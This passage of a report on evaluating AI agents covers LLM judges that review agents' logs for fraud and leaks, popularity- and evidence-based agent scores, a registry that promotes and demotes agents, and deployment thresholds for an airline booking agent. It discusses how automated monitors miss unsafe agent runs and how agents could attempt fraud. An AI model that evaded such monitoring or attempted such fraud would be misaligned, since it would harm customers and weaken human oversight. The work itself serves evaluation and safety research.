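The joint exercise also tested how well language models find harmful steps in agents' logs. Its strand on leaks and fraud had about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools. Two models served as agents and two others as judges. Speakers of each language then reviewed the judges' decisions.

One judge disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. For most languages the judges were more lenient than people, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. UK AISI concludes that such judges can give a rough indication but can't yet reliably replace human reviewers.

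Errors on this scale can change a safety score substantially. If people rated 40% of runs as safe, and a judge disagreed with them on 23% of runs, always by rating unsafe runs as safe, the judge's score would be 63%. Errors in the other direction would reduce the difference. The dataset was small and the models were anonymous, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to other judges. But the HAL team also used a language model to find violations, and the team's compliance figures could be too high if that model missed some.

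The exercise also supports recording the agent's reasoning, which can show unsafe intentions even when the outcome is harmless. People need clearer instructions too. The participants advise labelling safety and ability separately, since an agent that fails to commit fraud because it can't use the tools is not safe.

### Popularity as evidence

Some projects try to supplement benchmark scores with other public information. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) combines 18 signals into a single score for each of 50 agents. Benchmarks count for 35% of the score, adoption (downloads, installations and GitHub stars) for 25%, the tone of online discussion for 20%, and the health of the software project for 20%. Because it collects the signals continuously, it can show that developers have stopped maintaining an agent whose old benchmark score still looks good.

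To test the method, Gao and colleagues checked whether the benchmark and discussion parts alone predicted popularity among 35 agents with public code. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.52 with GitHub stars and 0.49 with the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. This is moderate evidence that the parts are related to popularity, but it doesn't show that popular agents work well in use, because the team had no data on failures or on whether users got what they needed.

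Closed products score badly on adoption, whatever their quality, if they have no public repository or package to count. OpenAI Codex, for example, ranked second of 11 agents on SWE-bench Verified but got zero for adoption. Among those 11 agents, the ranking by combined score had almost no relation to the ranking by SWE-bench score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem with closed agents and advise readers to also check benchmark rankings when comparing them.

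An agent without published benchmark results gets 0.5 for the benchmark part of its score. A developer whose agent averages 40% can therefore raise the agent's total by publishing nothing. The gain is only 0.035 points (0.35 × 0.1), but it rewards developers for withholding results, which registries should discourage. It would be better to report "no result" and rank such agents separately.

### Stated, demonstrated, independently tested

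*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades how an agent is built. It lists 40 capabilities, such as protecting secrets and keeping a run from continuing indefinitely. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for the strength of the evidence, from documentation up to independent testing. Fixed rules turn these ratings and grades into a level from 0 to 7 "stripes" for one released version of the agent.

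The separate evidence grade is the most useful idea here. The airline might state in its documentation that Booking Assistant asks before it charges a card. Its code might contain the check, its logs might show the check running, and an outside laboratory might try to bypass it. A yes-or-no field called "asks for confirmation" would not distinguish between these four kinds of evidence. In AgentStripes, an agent can't get more than two stripes until actual runs have demonstrated its safety behaviour.

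In a first trial, language models rated 30 public Python projects from their code and documentation alone. Seventeen projects got one stripe, and one project got two. The other 12 got no level because the models' input lacked the files needed to rate them. So far, the scale barely separates one agent from another.

When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of 30 results stayed the same, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. The choice of files therefore matters at least as much as the judges' consistency. Nearly every project had one of only two results, so the 27 matches are weaker evidence of consistency than they appear. Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results. They say the levels still need validation, and nobody yet knows whether an agent with four stripes causes fewer accidents than one with two.

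### A registry that promotes and demotes agents

Most registries record decisions that people have already made. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, built one on Amazon's AWS platform that uses test scores to help decide whether an agent is published. An agent starts as a draft and needs minimum scores to advance, including 0.90 for correctness, 0.90 for correct use of tools and 0.70 for helpfulness. A person must also approve it before it is published and other agents can find it. If its last test is more than seven days old, the registry starts a new one. An agent that fails can lose its published status and, after a grace period, be retired.

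This design addresses a weakness of public registries, where old scores can stay up indefinitely. However, the trial showed only that the software could carry out the steps. It used invented data and six agents for personnel questions, each given five prompts in the first evaluation. Kang and Wang simulated the demotion and changed dates by hand to test the seven-day rule. They describe the work as a check of the architecture, not a statistical test of agents.

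Even so, the gates gave doubtful results. One agent scored 0.80 for correctness, below the required 0.90, but is still marked "PASS" in the results table. The same model, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions and 0.22 in longer conversations. Kang and Wang sensibly kept it from publication because of the second score, but a registry that tested only single questions would have published it.

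Five prompts are also far too few for automatic decisions, because the registry would often promote poor agents and demote good ones by chance. If each answer is simply right or wrong, a 0.90 threshold requires five correct answers out of five. An agent with a true success rate of 80% passes 33% of the time (its pass^5). A good agent with a rate of 95% fails about 23% of the time, and has a 64% chance of failing at least once in four weekly tests.

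Kang and Wang call the cost of testing negligible, at $2.10 per agent per month, but that figure also depends on using five prompts. With 250 prompts, the monthly cost would be about $105, more than the $84 they estimate for 10,000 ordinary uses of their most expensive agent. Larger tests may still be worth the money.

### When a score can justify deployment

How much evidence an agent needs depends on what happens when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, because someone reviews its work, yet be unacceptable without supervision. They suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an organisation moves an agent from a trial to full use.

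A public score for the right version of an agent on similar tasks may be enough for a small trial in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. If the agent can spend money unsupervised, a public score is useful only for making a shortlist.

Suppose each successful rebooking saves the airline $5, each ordinary failure costs it $10 in staff time, and each severe failure, such as a charge to a stranger's card, costs it $2,000. Two agents that each succeed in 900 of 1,000 requests would both appear in a registry at 90%. If one has a single severe failure and the other has three, the first saves the airline $1,510 overall and the second costs it $2,470.

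A short test would probably miss the difference. HAL's design of 26 tasks with five runs each gives 130 attempts, and an agent that fails severely three times per thousand attempts would complete all 130 without a severe failure about two-thirds of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, the airline would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no severe failure. At HAL's average cost per attempt, that is about $5,500, though checking the logs could cost more.

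The airline could start by letting the agent propose changes to real bookings while employees carry them out. This would show how the agent handles the airline's own customers, languages and software before it can harm anyone. To measure consistency, the airline should run some requests several times in a test copy of its system. It should also have people check a random sample of apparent successes as well as the failures. The airline should measure its employees' error rate too, because otherwise it can't tell whether a 3% error rate for the agent is an improvement. Only 39% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey had been compared with an alternative such as existing software or human work.

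If the results are good, the airline could first let the agent make free, reversible changes without human approval, but still require approval for payments. It should repeat the tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change, and restore human approval immediately after a severe failure, however high the average score is.
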